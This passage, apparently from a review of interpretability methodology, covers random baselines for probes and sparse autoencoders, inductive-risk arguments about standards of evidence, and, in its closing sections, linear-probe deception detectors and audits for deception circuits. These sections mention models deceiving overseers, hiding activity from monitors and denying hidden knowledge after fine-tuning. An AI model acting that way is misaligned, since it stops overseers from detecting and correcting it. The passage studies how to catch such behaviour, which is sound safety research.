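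- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** For example, a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept and reports that the network computes it.

More data reduces only estimation error. To expose many of the mismatches, the paper recommends running the same analysis on B random versions of the network and computing

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

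If 3 of 100 random versions match the real network, p is 4/101, or about 4%. Twenty versions are enough to reach the 5% level only if none of them matches the real network.

Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing on every layer of trained BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions.

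Researchers were testing explanations against random baselines before they used SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues examined maps that highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier's decision. They randomised the classifier's weights and checked whether the maps changed, since a map that stays the same can't reveal much about what the classifier learned.

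Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, training SAEs on normal and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model then judged whether highlighted words matched each feature's description. Features from the normal and randomised versions of the largest model scored about the same, but in the smallest model, features from the randomised versions scored noticeably lower.

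The scoring method did detect a complete absence of structure: scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared. A random network doesn't scramble its input like this, because the same word always enters as the same vector. An SAE can therefore find a feature that responds to one word, and the label "responds to this word" is correct. The result is a false positive only if someone takes the high score as evidence of something the model learned.

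Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differed more clearly in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one word or a few.

### Random baselines for the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model, but first they tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them. The SAEs had the correct number of features and average number active at a time, which researchers wouldn't know for a real model.

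Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can explain the same share of the variance in the data but recover very different shares of the true features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three designs recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, and the other three recovered almost none despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

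They then trained SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B, whose true features nobody knows, and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions stay random. The SAE can adjust how strong a signal must be to activate a feature, and it can learn the decoder.
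- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The feature directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The best handicapped version scored close to the ordinary SAE on each test: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated labelling, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. A causal edit might move features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The causal editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

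These headline figures don't all come from the same baseline, however. The results for one SAE design in layer 12 show the difference.

| | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary SAE** | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| **Soft-frozen decoder** | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| **Frozen decoder** | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| **Frozen encoder** | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The near-matches on labelling and causal editing come from the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature. The soft-frozen version's encoder also learns freely. This is only part of the explanation, because performance held up fairly well when the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves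 a learned component of only 0.31. Causal editing fell to 0.68 and probing to 0.64.

The causal editing scores are also easier to judge against 0.5 than against zero, because an edit that does nothing never changes the intended fact but always preserves the others, and so scores about 0.5. The ordinary SAE scored 0.22 above that level, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder 0.05. In layer 19, even the ordinary SAE scored only 0.51, so we can conclude little about the baselines from their similar scores there.

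Korznikov and colleagues report that ordinary SAEs did significantly better than handicapped ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, with only three training runs per version. The tests can therefore distinguish the two to some extent, but not well enough for a high score to be strong evidence that an SAE is good. Both the ordinary SAE and the soft-frozen one, for example, would meet a pass mark of 0.85 on automated labelling. Probing has another problem because the experimenter picks the best of 73,728 features, and among that many, almost any concept will have a few that track it by chance.

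These results don't show that every SAE feature is spurious. The labelling score, for instance, is an average over 200 features, so two SAEs could have the same score even if one contained many real features and the other none. Korznikov and colleagues describe the results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

### When a random network is too strict

Comparing a trained model with a random network is the right way to test whether training created a feature, but it can be too strict a test of whether the feature is present or whether the model uses it.

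A probe that can identify a word can usually identify its part of speech, because a word like "quickly" is nearly always an adverb. Random layers preserve much of that information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore warns against concluding that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech. They contain it, but the test measures only what the trained model adds to the random baseline.

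The same problem would affect the IOI circuit, whose name mover heads copy a name from the input. A probe could probably read that name just as well in a random network, so the randomisation test would reject the feature even though the trained model needs it for its answer. If the claim being tested is that the model uses the feature, this rejection would be a false negative.

Researchers can make the comparison more specific by randomising only part of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested how well the latitude and longitude of places could be predicted from their names using Pythia-160M, with the trained word vectors kept and all the later layers randomised. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and this dropped to about 38% by the end of the randomised layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones,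 which suggests that the trained layers add to the geographical information in the word vectors or at least preserve it better.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. It introduced images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map should highlight that object. Guided backpropagation, which had done badly in the original test, passed the new version. The original test may therefore have rejected a usable method.

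### Null, positive and consequence rates

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* proposes three rates for evaluating a test:

- The *null acceptance rate* is the share of deliberately empty candidates that the test accepts. It estimates the false positive rate for candidates of that kind.
- The *positive acceptance rate* is the share of known good candidates that it accepts, which is one minus the false negative rate.
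- The *consequence agreement rate* is the share of accepted candidates that also pass an independent test of what the explanation implies.

A test that rejects every explanation has a perfect null acceptance rate, so the positive rate is needed too. In the paper's experiments on simplified physical models, for example, a pair of criteria accepted none of 72 empty candidates and all 24 genuine ones. The consequence rate resembles the share of accepted explanations that are right, but errors in the independent test also affect it.

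The paper applies these ideas to SAEs for two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It labels a feature by *enrichment*, which is how often a particular next token (roughly, a word) occurs when the feature is active, divided by how often it occurs in general. If "river" makes up 0.1% of all tokens but 2% of the tokens that follow when a feature is active, its enrichment is 20. A feature passes if its enrichment is above 4.

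The test rejected all 16 null candidates, four for each SAE:

- a random direction
- a real feature's direction with its coordinates shuffled
- a real feature's direction with added noise
- a feature that was almost never active

None of the 16 candidates passed, so the null acceptance rate was zero, but the paper acknowledges that the set "tests little". No candidate had an enrichment above 1.2, which is far from passing. Even if the candidates were independent draws from a single population of bad features, the result would be consistent with a true acceptance rate as high as 17%.

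The independent test was ablation. For each SAE, the experiment removed the contribution of each of the 150 most enriched features in turn and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the associated word. It counted a feature as supported if predictions of that word worsened significantly more than predictions of other words. Of the 600 features, 191 had words that were too rare in the test data, including 118 whose word was the "send" in "Townsend", and four had no suitable control. Ablation supported 45% of the remaining 405. There is no positive acceptance rate for enrichment, because the experiment chose features with high enrichment, which were all bound to pass.

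Each feature had three control features with similar levels of activity but different associated words. Ablation supported the controls in only 0.5% of cases when a majority of the three had to pass, and in about 2% when the paper used only the first control. So the 45% isn't just a result of disturbing the model, and enrichment carries information about what a feature affects. But more than half of the features that passed the enrichment test had no support from ablation.

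### How many real effects ablation missed

The ablation test may have missed the effects of some of the unsupported 55% of features. To estimate how many, the paper repeated the test with directions that should strongly affect the associated word, chosen from the gradient of that word's logit. The test detected these positive controls at very different rates.

| SAE | Positive controls detected | Enriched features supported |
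|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M, layer 4** | 79% | 24% |
| **Pythia-160M, layer 8** | 100% | 54% |
| **Pythia-410M, layer 8** | 7% | 42% |
| **Pythia-410M, layer 16** | 55% | 58% |

In layer 8 of Pythia-410M, removing the control direction usually harmed other words more than the intended one, so the control had failed. The test also supported far more ordinary features than controls there, so the 7% measured in that layer can't be its real sensitivity. The paper relies only on results from the two SAEs for Pythia-160M, where the test detected 90% of the controls overall and supported 40% of the enriched features.

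If the test also detects 90% of real effects among ordinary features and never gives false support, the share of these features with a real effect is 0.40 / 0.90, or about 44%. Missed effects would then account for only four of the 60 percentage points without support. But ordinary features probably have weaker effects than the positive controls, which were chosen for their strong influence and so don't show how many weak effects the test misses. If the test detected only half of the real effects among ordinary features, the share would be 0.40 / 0.50, or 80%.

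A second intervention, activating each feature where it was normally inactive, supported 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. This suggests that ablation missed many features. Together, the two interventions supported 70%. However, the activation test had no matched controls, so some of the extra support may be false. It also tests an effect claim, because it activates features where the model didn't.

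As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, redundancy can cause false negatives for features, as it did for the name movers in the IOI circuit. Some features may also have failed because their labels were too narrow. A feature that represents rivers in general might help predict many words, so a test on the single word "river" could miss most of its effect.

### Discovery scores and the effects of interventions

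Researchers often find features by how well their activity tracks a behaviour, then use them to change that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that how well a feature tracks a behaviour generally can't determine the size, or even the direction, of the change. Data from normal inputs show the model's response only to the activations those inputs produce, and an intervention can produce different ones. For instance, if unit 3 in a toy network is always 0 on normal inputs, data from those inputs can't show whether the output is unit 1 plus unit 3 or unit 1 minus unit 3.

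In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. A statistical method for finding relevant features ranked one feature first and another 23rd. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but ablating the 23rd raised it to 40.3%. The researchers selected this example after seeing their main results, so it shows that a lower-ranked feature can have a larger effect than the top-ranked one, but not how often this happens.

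In wider experiments on four language models, they predicted the effect of ablating each feature in two ways, from a probe and from the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the activations. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17–35%.

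The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong and the probe looked only at the last word of the prompt. For about a third of the selected features in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the gradient predicted a noticeable effect but the probe predicted almost none. Nearly all of these features were never active at the last word. A probe that covered every position would avoid much of this problem, although Guo and colleagues found that such probes still overestimated the effects.

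Gradients take little compute, so a researcher can use them to choose which of thousands of features to ablate, but they are reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's highest observed activity, most gradient-based predictions were off by more than half. Gradients also support only the claim that changing a feature affects the output, not the claim that the model uses that feature.

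Researchers can label features by the tests they have passed instead of reducing all this evidence to a single verdict. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature a "candidate" when it correlates with a concept, "validated" when the correlation holds on new data and against matched controls, and "causal" only when it also passes intervention tests. A feature that failed the intervention tests because of a backup pathway would still count as validated, so the false negative would affect only the causal claim.

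## How the costs of error should set the standard of evidence

The evidence for a feature labeled "candidate" may be strong enough to justify another day of experiments but much too weak to justify releasing a model, because a mistake would do far more harm in the second case. Philosophers of science have argued since the late 1940s about whether the potential harm from a mistake should affect what scientists accept.

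### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known argument that they should. It has four premises:

1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
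4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how serious it would be, ethically, to make a mistake.

Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. In his quality-control examples, we should demand strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He also wonders how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever consciously asked themselves the question in that form.

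Choosing a significance level is one example of this decision, and Rudner notes that the usual levels rest on custom. He adds that anyone who uses the 5% level will be wrong once in twenty times in the long run. But when most of the hypotheses tested are wrong, far more than one in twenty of those that pass will also be wrong, so a scientist who chooses 5% for Rudner's reason takes a larger risk than intended.

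*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) takes the term *inductive risk* from the philosopher Carl Hempel, and uses it to mean the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists run this risk well before they accept any hypothesis, when they choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results. Her main example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists classified the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven experts disagreed so often that they voted, and treated four votes out of seven as a consensus. Calling every borderline slide healthy will make dioxin look safer than it may be, which leads to weak regulation and harms public health, while calling every borderline slide cancerous may impose needless costs on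 industry.

Interpretability researchers make similar choices. Wang and colleagues had to decide how large an effect a head needed to count as a backup name mover, and anyone who tests a circuit has to choose whether to replace activations with zeros, means or resampled values. Each choice makes either false positives or false negatives more likely, even before anyone sets a pass mark.

Douglas points out that only a better test can reduce both kinds of error at once. Better tests are expensive in toxicology, where a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Running a language model on another thousand prompts costs very little, so interpretability researchers can often reduce the errors due to small samples. But more prompts can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

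### Objections from Jeffrey and Levi

Rudner's conclusion conflicts with the ideal of value-free science. *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023) describes this ideal as allowing non-scientific values to influence which topics scientists study but not how they assess the evidence.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defends something close to this ideal by rejecting the first premise. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children should demand more certainty than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. If the scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe, the verdict may be wrong for one of them. If the scientist applies the doctor's standard to everybody, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.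 Jeffrey concludes that scientists should report how probable the hypothesis is and let each user decide what to do.

Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% is still accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, which needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probabilities. Douglas argues instead that a reported result already depends on choices the scientist made earlier. A doctor or regulator who sees only the final figure can't tell how the pathologists treated the borderline slides.

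Levi (1962), in *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, keeps the first premise but denies that accepting a hypothesis amounts to acting on it. Audi (1982), in *Philosophy Of Science On The Moral Neutrality Of Scientific Acceptance*, illustrates the difference with Rudner's example. A scientist can accept that a drug is not toxic, and plan further tests, while refusing to support its general use. Audi also reports Levi's view that scientists who have committed to their discipline's rules of inference don't need to make further value judgments. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* observes that value judgments may be implicit in how a community chooses those rules.

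Jeffrey's advice suits interpretability in one respect. One reader might use a circuit to plan an experiment and another might take the same circuit as evidence that a model is safe, so a published score with measured error rates is more useful than a verdict alone. But nobody can turn most of these scores into a probability, because nobody knows how often the tests accept wrong explanations or reject right ones. Levi's answer is also hard to apply, since the field has no settled rules, such as an agreed pass mark for faithfulness. For now, whoever chooses the pass mark also chooses how much of each error to risk, even if they never think about the costs.

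Douglas accepts Hempel's point that values have no bearing on whether the evidence supports a hypothesis, only on how much support to demand. A developer that would lose money from a delay has no more reason than anyone else to believe that its model is safe, but it has an incentive to demand too little evidence because other people would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model.

### The cost threshold

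The amount of support to demand follows from the two costs. Let *p* be the probability that an explanation is right, given all the evidence. Let C_fp be the cost of accepting it if it is wrong, and C_fn the cost of rejecting it if it is right, each compared with making the correct decision. Then

expected cost of accepting = (1 − *p*) × C_fp

expected cost of rejecting = *p* × C_fn

Accepting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × C_fp < *p* × C_fn. Adding *p* × C_fp to both sides gives C_fp < *p* × (C_fp + C_fn), so the rule is to accept when

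*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

This is a special case of what Jeffrey calls the Bayes criterion, choosing the action with the highest expected value. In his example, someone deciding whether to skate on a lake thinks there is an 80% chance that the ice will hold. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the threshold is 50%, so the skater should try the ice.

How probable an explanation must be before we act on it depends only on the ratio of the two costs of error. If acting on a wrong explanation costs 99 times as much as setting aside a right one, the threshold is 99 / (99 + 1), or 99%. If missing a real lead costs 20 times as much as following a false one, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 20), or about 5%. Jeffrey finds a case with an even lower threshold in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates argues that we should inquire even though we can't be sure that inquiry leads to knowledge.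 If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, looking makes sense even when the probability of finding it is only about one in a thousand.

The threshold also shows which test to use. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 candidate explanations are right. The looser test has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20%, while the stricter test has rates of 1% and 40%. The table gives the total cost of the mistakes under each policy.

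| Policy | Wrong acceptance costs 99, wrong rejection 1 | Wrong acceptance costs 1, wrong rejection 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept everything** | 89,100 | 900 |
| **Use the looser test** | 4,475 | 445 |
| **Use the stricter test** | 931 | 809 |
| **Accept nothing** | 100 | 2,000 |

When missed leads are the main worry, the looser test does little more than half as much harm as the stricter one. When wrong acceptances are the main worry, the stricter test is better than the looser one, but accepting no explanations is better than using either, because an explanation that passes the stricter test has only an 87% chance of being right, well short of the 99% required.

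The rule assumes that one must accept or reject now, but often one can run another experiment first. This is worth doing if the experiment could change the decision and the mistakes it would prevent matter more than the time and resources it would take.

It also assumes that somebody can estimate *p*. When nobody can, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option with the least bad worst case. With costs of 99 and 1, a direct choice between accepting and rejecting would then favour rejection whatever the evidence. Jeffrey thought this was too pessimistic as a general policy because it treats nature as an opponent trying to hurt us, although he allowed that extreme caution is sometimes appropriate. His criticism has less force when the object of study might actually behave like an opponent. One problem with monitoring that Barez and colleagues list is that a model may learn to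 hide suspicious activity from the monitor.

### Claims of safety and claims of danger

A strict test is easy to mistake for a cautious one. It reduces wrong acceptances, but whether a wrong acceptance is the dangerous error depends on the content of the explanation.

| Claim | Accepted although wrong | Rejected although right |
|---|---|---|
| **"The model has no mechanism for deceiving its overseers"** | Misses a danger | Holds back a safe model |
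| **"This circuit makes the model deceive its overseers"** | Raises a false alarm | Misses a danger |

A strict test is the cautious choice for the first claim, but for the second it increases the risk of missing a danger. Suppose the name mover heads in GPT-2 small had copied something harmful instead of a name. Backup heads compensate when the name mover heads are ablated, so a test that required the behaviour to stop after ablation would have failed to identify the name mover heads as a cause.

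Accepting every claim of danger would not be a solution, because false alarms can also do harm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people die whether regulators approve a harmful drug or reject one that would have saved lives. Similarly, a developer who believed a false alarm about a model could replace the model with a less safe one.

Rejecting a claim of danger is also different from accepting a claim of safety. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computations. The circuit could be in the other 70%. To see how much the search should reassure us, suppose there was a 10% chance that such a circuit existed, that it was equally likely to be anywhere, and that the search would certainly have found it in the part examined. The chance that it exists is now

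(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7%

If releasing a deceptive model is 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the chance that the model is deceptive has to fall below 1% before the team releases it. To reach that threshold, the team would need to search about 91% of the model and find nothing. If the search misses a fifth of the circuits in the parts it covers, even a search of the whole model that found nothing would leave a chance of about 2%. The false negative rate of a test for danger therefore limits how confident anyone can be in a safety claim based on it.

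Nobody knows how to measure what share of a model's computations a search has covered. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers at least state what they searched. For example, researchers could report that they found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of how much each part affects the output), rather than claim that none exists.

### Standards for five uses

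The same reasoning gives different standards of evidence for different uses. One use below is to support a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose.

| Use | If a wrong explanation is accepted | If a right explanation is rejected | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generating hypotheses** | Somebody wastes time on a follow-up experiment | A good idea may disappear | Lenient |
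| **Auditing before release** | The team investigates a problem that isn't there | A dangerous model may reach users | Lenient for signs of danger |
| **Monitoring in use** | The monitor watches for the wrong thing | The developer loses a useful warning sign | Strict for the explanation, adjustable for each alert |
| **Editing a model** | The edit damages unrelated abilities | Part of the unwanted behaviour survives | Strict for each part to be changed |
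| **Supporting a safety case** | The developer relies on a protection that doesn't exist | The developer needs other evidence, or a delay | Strict |

Barez and colleagues set similar priorities for three of these uses. For auditing, they emphasise *recall*, the share of real problems that a method finds. For editing, they emphasise *precision*, the share of the method's findings that are right. For monitoring, they emphasise scalability and robustness.

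Monitoring involves two decisions, and errors in each have different consequences. The developer first decides whether to believe an explanation, such as that a certain feature is active when the model intends to deceive. If the explanation is wrong, neither an alert based on it nor the absence of one is reliable. The developer then decides how active the feature must be to trigger an alert. An alert that only sends the output to a person for review takes a few minutes of their time, so the trigger can be sensitive, but one that blocks the answer also deprives the user of it. The right setting also depends on how often real deception occurs, since a sensitive monitor for a rare event will mostly produce false alarms.

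Editing also involves two claims. The first is that certain parts produce the unwanted behaviour, and a mistake about this can damage the rest of the model. According to Barez and colleagues, early editing methods such as ROME caused substantial side effects, which newer methods have largely reduced. The second is a safety claim, that the edit has removed the behaviour. They list as one risk a report that the circuit for deception is gone when a backup pathway has taken over. A developer can be strict about both claims, which means editing fewer parts in the first case and searching more for backup pathways before declaring success in the second.

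### For and against strict tests

False confidence is the main argument for strictness. Barez and colleagues describe three mistaken inferences that can lead to it:

- A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations accurately, so it must describe how the model computes them.
- A circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on the test inputs, so it must be the whole mechanism.
- A feature has a clear meaning to humans, so the model must use it.

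In each case, a strict test of the stronger claim would catch the mistake, while a lenient test of the weaker claim would encourage it. They also imagine a safety team that selects the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none contributes to deception, and declares the model safer. The team never tested features with harmless descriptions, which might have contributed. Stricter tests of the 1,000 features would only have made the search less sensitive. The strict standard should apply to the final inference, from "these features don't contribute" to "the model is safer".

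The other reason to require stronger evidence is wasted work. A false lead wastes little time if one person can check it in an afternoon, but much more if other teams build on it first. In the example with costs of 1 and 20, a follow-up project that took 20 times as long would raise the threshold from 5% to 50%. Barez and colleagues add that heavy investment in interpretability could delay safeguards based on a model's behaviour, which a researcher looking at one explanation would probably not take into account.

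Few methods other than interpretability examine what happens inside a model. A behavioural test could miss deceptive reasoning that doesn't show in the model's answers. This is a reason to keep weak internal evidence of danger, at least until somebody has followed it up. It is a weaker reason to rely on interpretability in general. Barez and colleagues report that tools for reading a model's activations have so far given no clear advantage to AI agents that investigate other models.

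A strict test may also reject an early explanation that needs only some repair. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers explained small networks trained on *group operations*, a family of mathematical operations that includes addition on a clock face. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and gave a broader account that included them. Accepting the first explanation as final would have been a mistake, but a test that rejected everything incomplete would have discarded two explanations that turned out to be parts of a better one.

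A wrong rejection is also harder to correct than a wrong acceptance early in research. People use, repeat and criticise the ideas that pass, so later work can expose a wrong one, but they tend to forget the ideas that fail. Accepting a wrong idea loses this advantage if nobody checks the accepted ideas, or if a developer acts on them before anyone has checked them.

### A lenient screen followed by a strict test

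The arguments for leniency mostly concern early research, while those for strictness mostly concern claims that somebody will rely on. Researchers can therefore start with a quick, lenient screen that discards obvious failures, then accept only the explanations that also pass a strict test on data not used in the screen.

Let the screen have a false positive rate of *a*₁ and a false negative rate of *b*₁, and the second test *a*₂ and *b*₂. If the errors are independent,

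combined *a* = *a*₁ × *a*₂

combined *b* = 1 − (1 − *b*₁) × (1 − *b*₂)

Suppose the screen accepts 20% of wrong explanations and rejects 5% of right ones, while the second test accepts 1% of wrong ones and rejects 20% of right ones. The combined *a* is 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2%, and the combined *b* is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24%. The numbers for 1,000 candidates, 100 of them right, are as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Share that is right |
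|---|---|---|---|
| **All candidates** | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| **After the screen** | 95 | 180 | 35% |
| **After both tests** | 76 | 1.8 | 98% |
| **Second test alone** | 80 | 9 | 90% |

The screen discards five correct explanations, one of which the second test would have rejected anyway. In return, the researchers run the expensive second test on 275 candidates instead of 1,000 and accept about two wrong explanations instead of nine. The screen has to be lenient because the second test can't recover anything the screen discards.

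Each stage can also justify a different action. A candidate that passes the screen has a 35% chance of being right, well above a 5% threshold for treating it as a lead. If it passes both tests, the chance is just under 98%, so a use that requires 99% needs a third check. If the candidates are claims of danger, those that fail the second test shouldn't be dismissed on that basis alone, because the test rejects 19 of the 95 right explanations that reach it. They should be marked "unresolved" unless further evidence lowers their probability enough to dismiss them.

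Fresh data catches wrong explanations that passed the screen by luck on particular prompts, but it can't remove a flaw that both tests share. In general,

combined *a* = *a*₁ × (the rate at which wrong explanations that passed the screen also pass the second test)

and a shared flaw makes the second factor larger than *a*₂. In the worst case, every wrong explanation that can pass the second test also passes the screen. The combined rate is then 1% instead of 0.2%, and the screen provides no protection against wrong explanations at all. Nine of them pass, along with 76 right ones, so about 11% of the accepted explanations are wrong. That is slightly worse than using the second test alone, because the screen has still lost some right ones.

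The result can be worse still if the researchers measured their error rates on the wrong kind of candidate. Suppose the rates of 20% and 1% are correct for ordinary wrong explanations, such as random directions, but 5% of the wrong candidates pass both tests every time because of a flaw in the tests. All 45 of these are accepted, along with about two other wrong candidates, so 38% of the accepted explanations are wrong. The illusory direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network is this kind of candidate, because a second patching test would accept it no matter how strict the pass mark was, even on new data.

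Shared flaws have the opposite effect on false negatives. If both tests reject the same correct explanations, they reject fewer in total, and in the example the combined *b* could fall from 24% to 20%. But those explanations would fail no matter how often the tests were repeated. For example, if a backup head has no effect when ablated alone, two tests that each ablate one head at a time will both reject a correct explanation that includes it.

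The second test should therefore use a different method as well as different data. For instance, after screening directions by patching, a researcher could measure how much the part of each direction that affects the output varies on normal inputs, or trace which components write to and read from each direction.

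## Measured error rates in safety uses: deception detectors and audits

A developer who suspects a model of deceiving people can look for signs of deception in its activations, usually with a linear probe. The probe learns one direction in a layer's activations and scores each response by how far its activations lie along that direction. Adding a threshold turns the probe into a detector that flags responses with scores above the threshold.

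The explanation behind the detector is that the direction represents deception. That claim can be wrong, and the detector can also misjudge individual responses, either by raising a *false alarm* on an honest response or by missing a deceptive one, which lowers its recall. Papers on detectors call the false alarm rate the "false positive rate", but it differs from the rate at which a validation test accepts wrong explanations.

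### How a wrong explanation produces detector errors

In typical training data, true answers also follow instructions and are the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability. A probe could learn any of these properties and score equally well. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues built datasets that separate these properties in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). In one example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The false answer, "[11]", follows the instruction, and the true answer, "(13)", does not.

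They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the ROC curve), which here is the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer as more honest than a random false one. A score near 0 means the ranking is backwards. On this test, using Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, including one trained on nearly 130,000 responses that scored 0.032. The remaining probe scored 0.956 but ranked answers backwards on other tests.

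For most of these probes, then, the direction partly represents whether the answer follows instructions. A detector that uses such a direction will tend to miss lies that a user or developer asked for and raise false alarms on honest answers that break an instruction.

A wrong explanation can also go unnoticed when the detector works well on familiar data. von Klinski and colleagues had models play flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs. Most earlier probes separated these characters' answers from the ordinary assistant's with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. But the instruction to play a character appeared only with the false answers, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When both kinds of answer followed the same instruction, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44.

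The researchers' own probe, whose training data included instructions to answer falsely, scored 0.98 in this harder setting. It was also perfect on the three tests for confounding properties, but the researchers had designed its training data with those properties in mind. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.17 when both kinds of answer followed the same instruction.

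A model may not have a deception direction. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, point out that deception describes what a system believes and wants, while a direction is part of how it computes. Such descriptions sometimes match directions closely, as seems to be the case for refusal. But deception might combine several simpler abilities, or it might resemble a chess program's preference for a move, which results from a long search and isn't stored in any one variable.

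### Recall and AUROC

In an influential early paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the released code. The detector judges a response by its average score over many tokens, but the code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. Setting the threshold on whole responses, with no other change, lowered recall on role-play scenarios from 96% to 73%, raising the share of missed lies from 4% to 27%.

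Cooney and colleagues also tested detectors on models fine-tuned to hide something, such as a model that assumes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of honest responses that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. For the Goldowsky-Dill probe, the median was 85% on models prompted to lie but 52% on the fine-tuned ones. A new probe, which uses activations from when the model answers "did you lie?", dropped from 81% to 65%.

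Each threshold was set so that 1% of ordinary responses would raise an alarm. One probe had a balanced accuracy of 52%. If its false alarm rate was also 1% on the test questions, its recall was 2 × 52% − 99%, or about 5%. Its AUROC was 0.75, which sounds much better.

AUROC can't reveal the error rates at a chosen threshold because it averages over all thresholds. Consider two detectors:

- With the first, every lie scores higher than 95% of honest responses but lower than the other 5%. The AUROC is 0.95. If only 1% of honest responses may raise an alarm, the threshold is above every lie, and recall is zero.
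- With the second, 90% of lies score higher than every honest response, and the other 10% look just like honest responses. The AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95 again, but recall at a 1% false alarm rate is about 90%.

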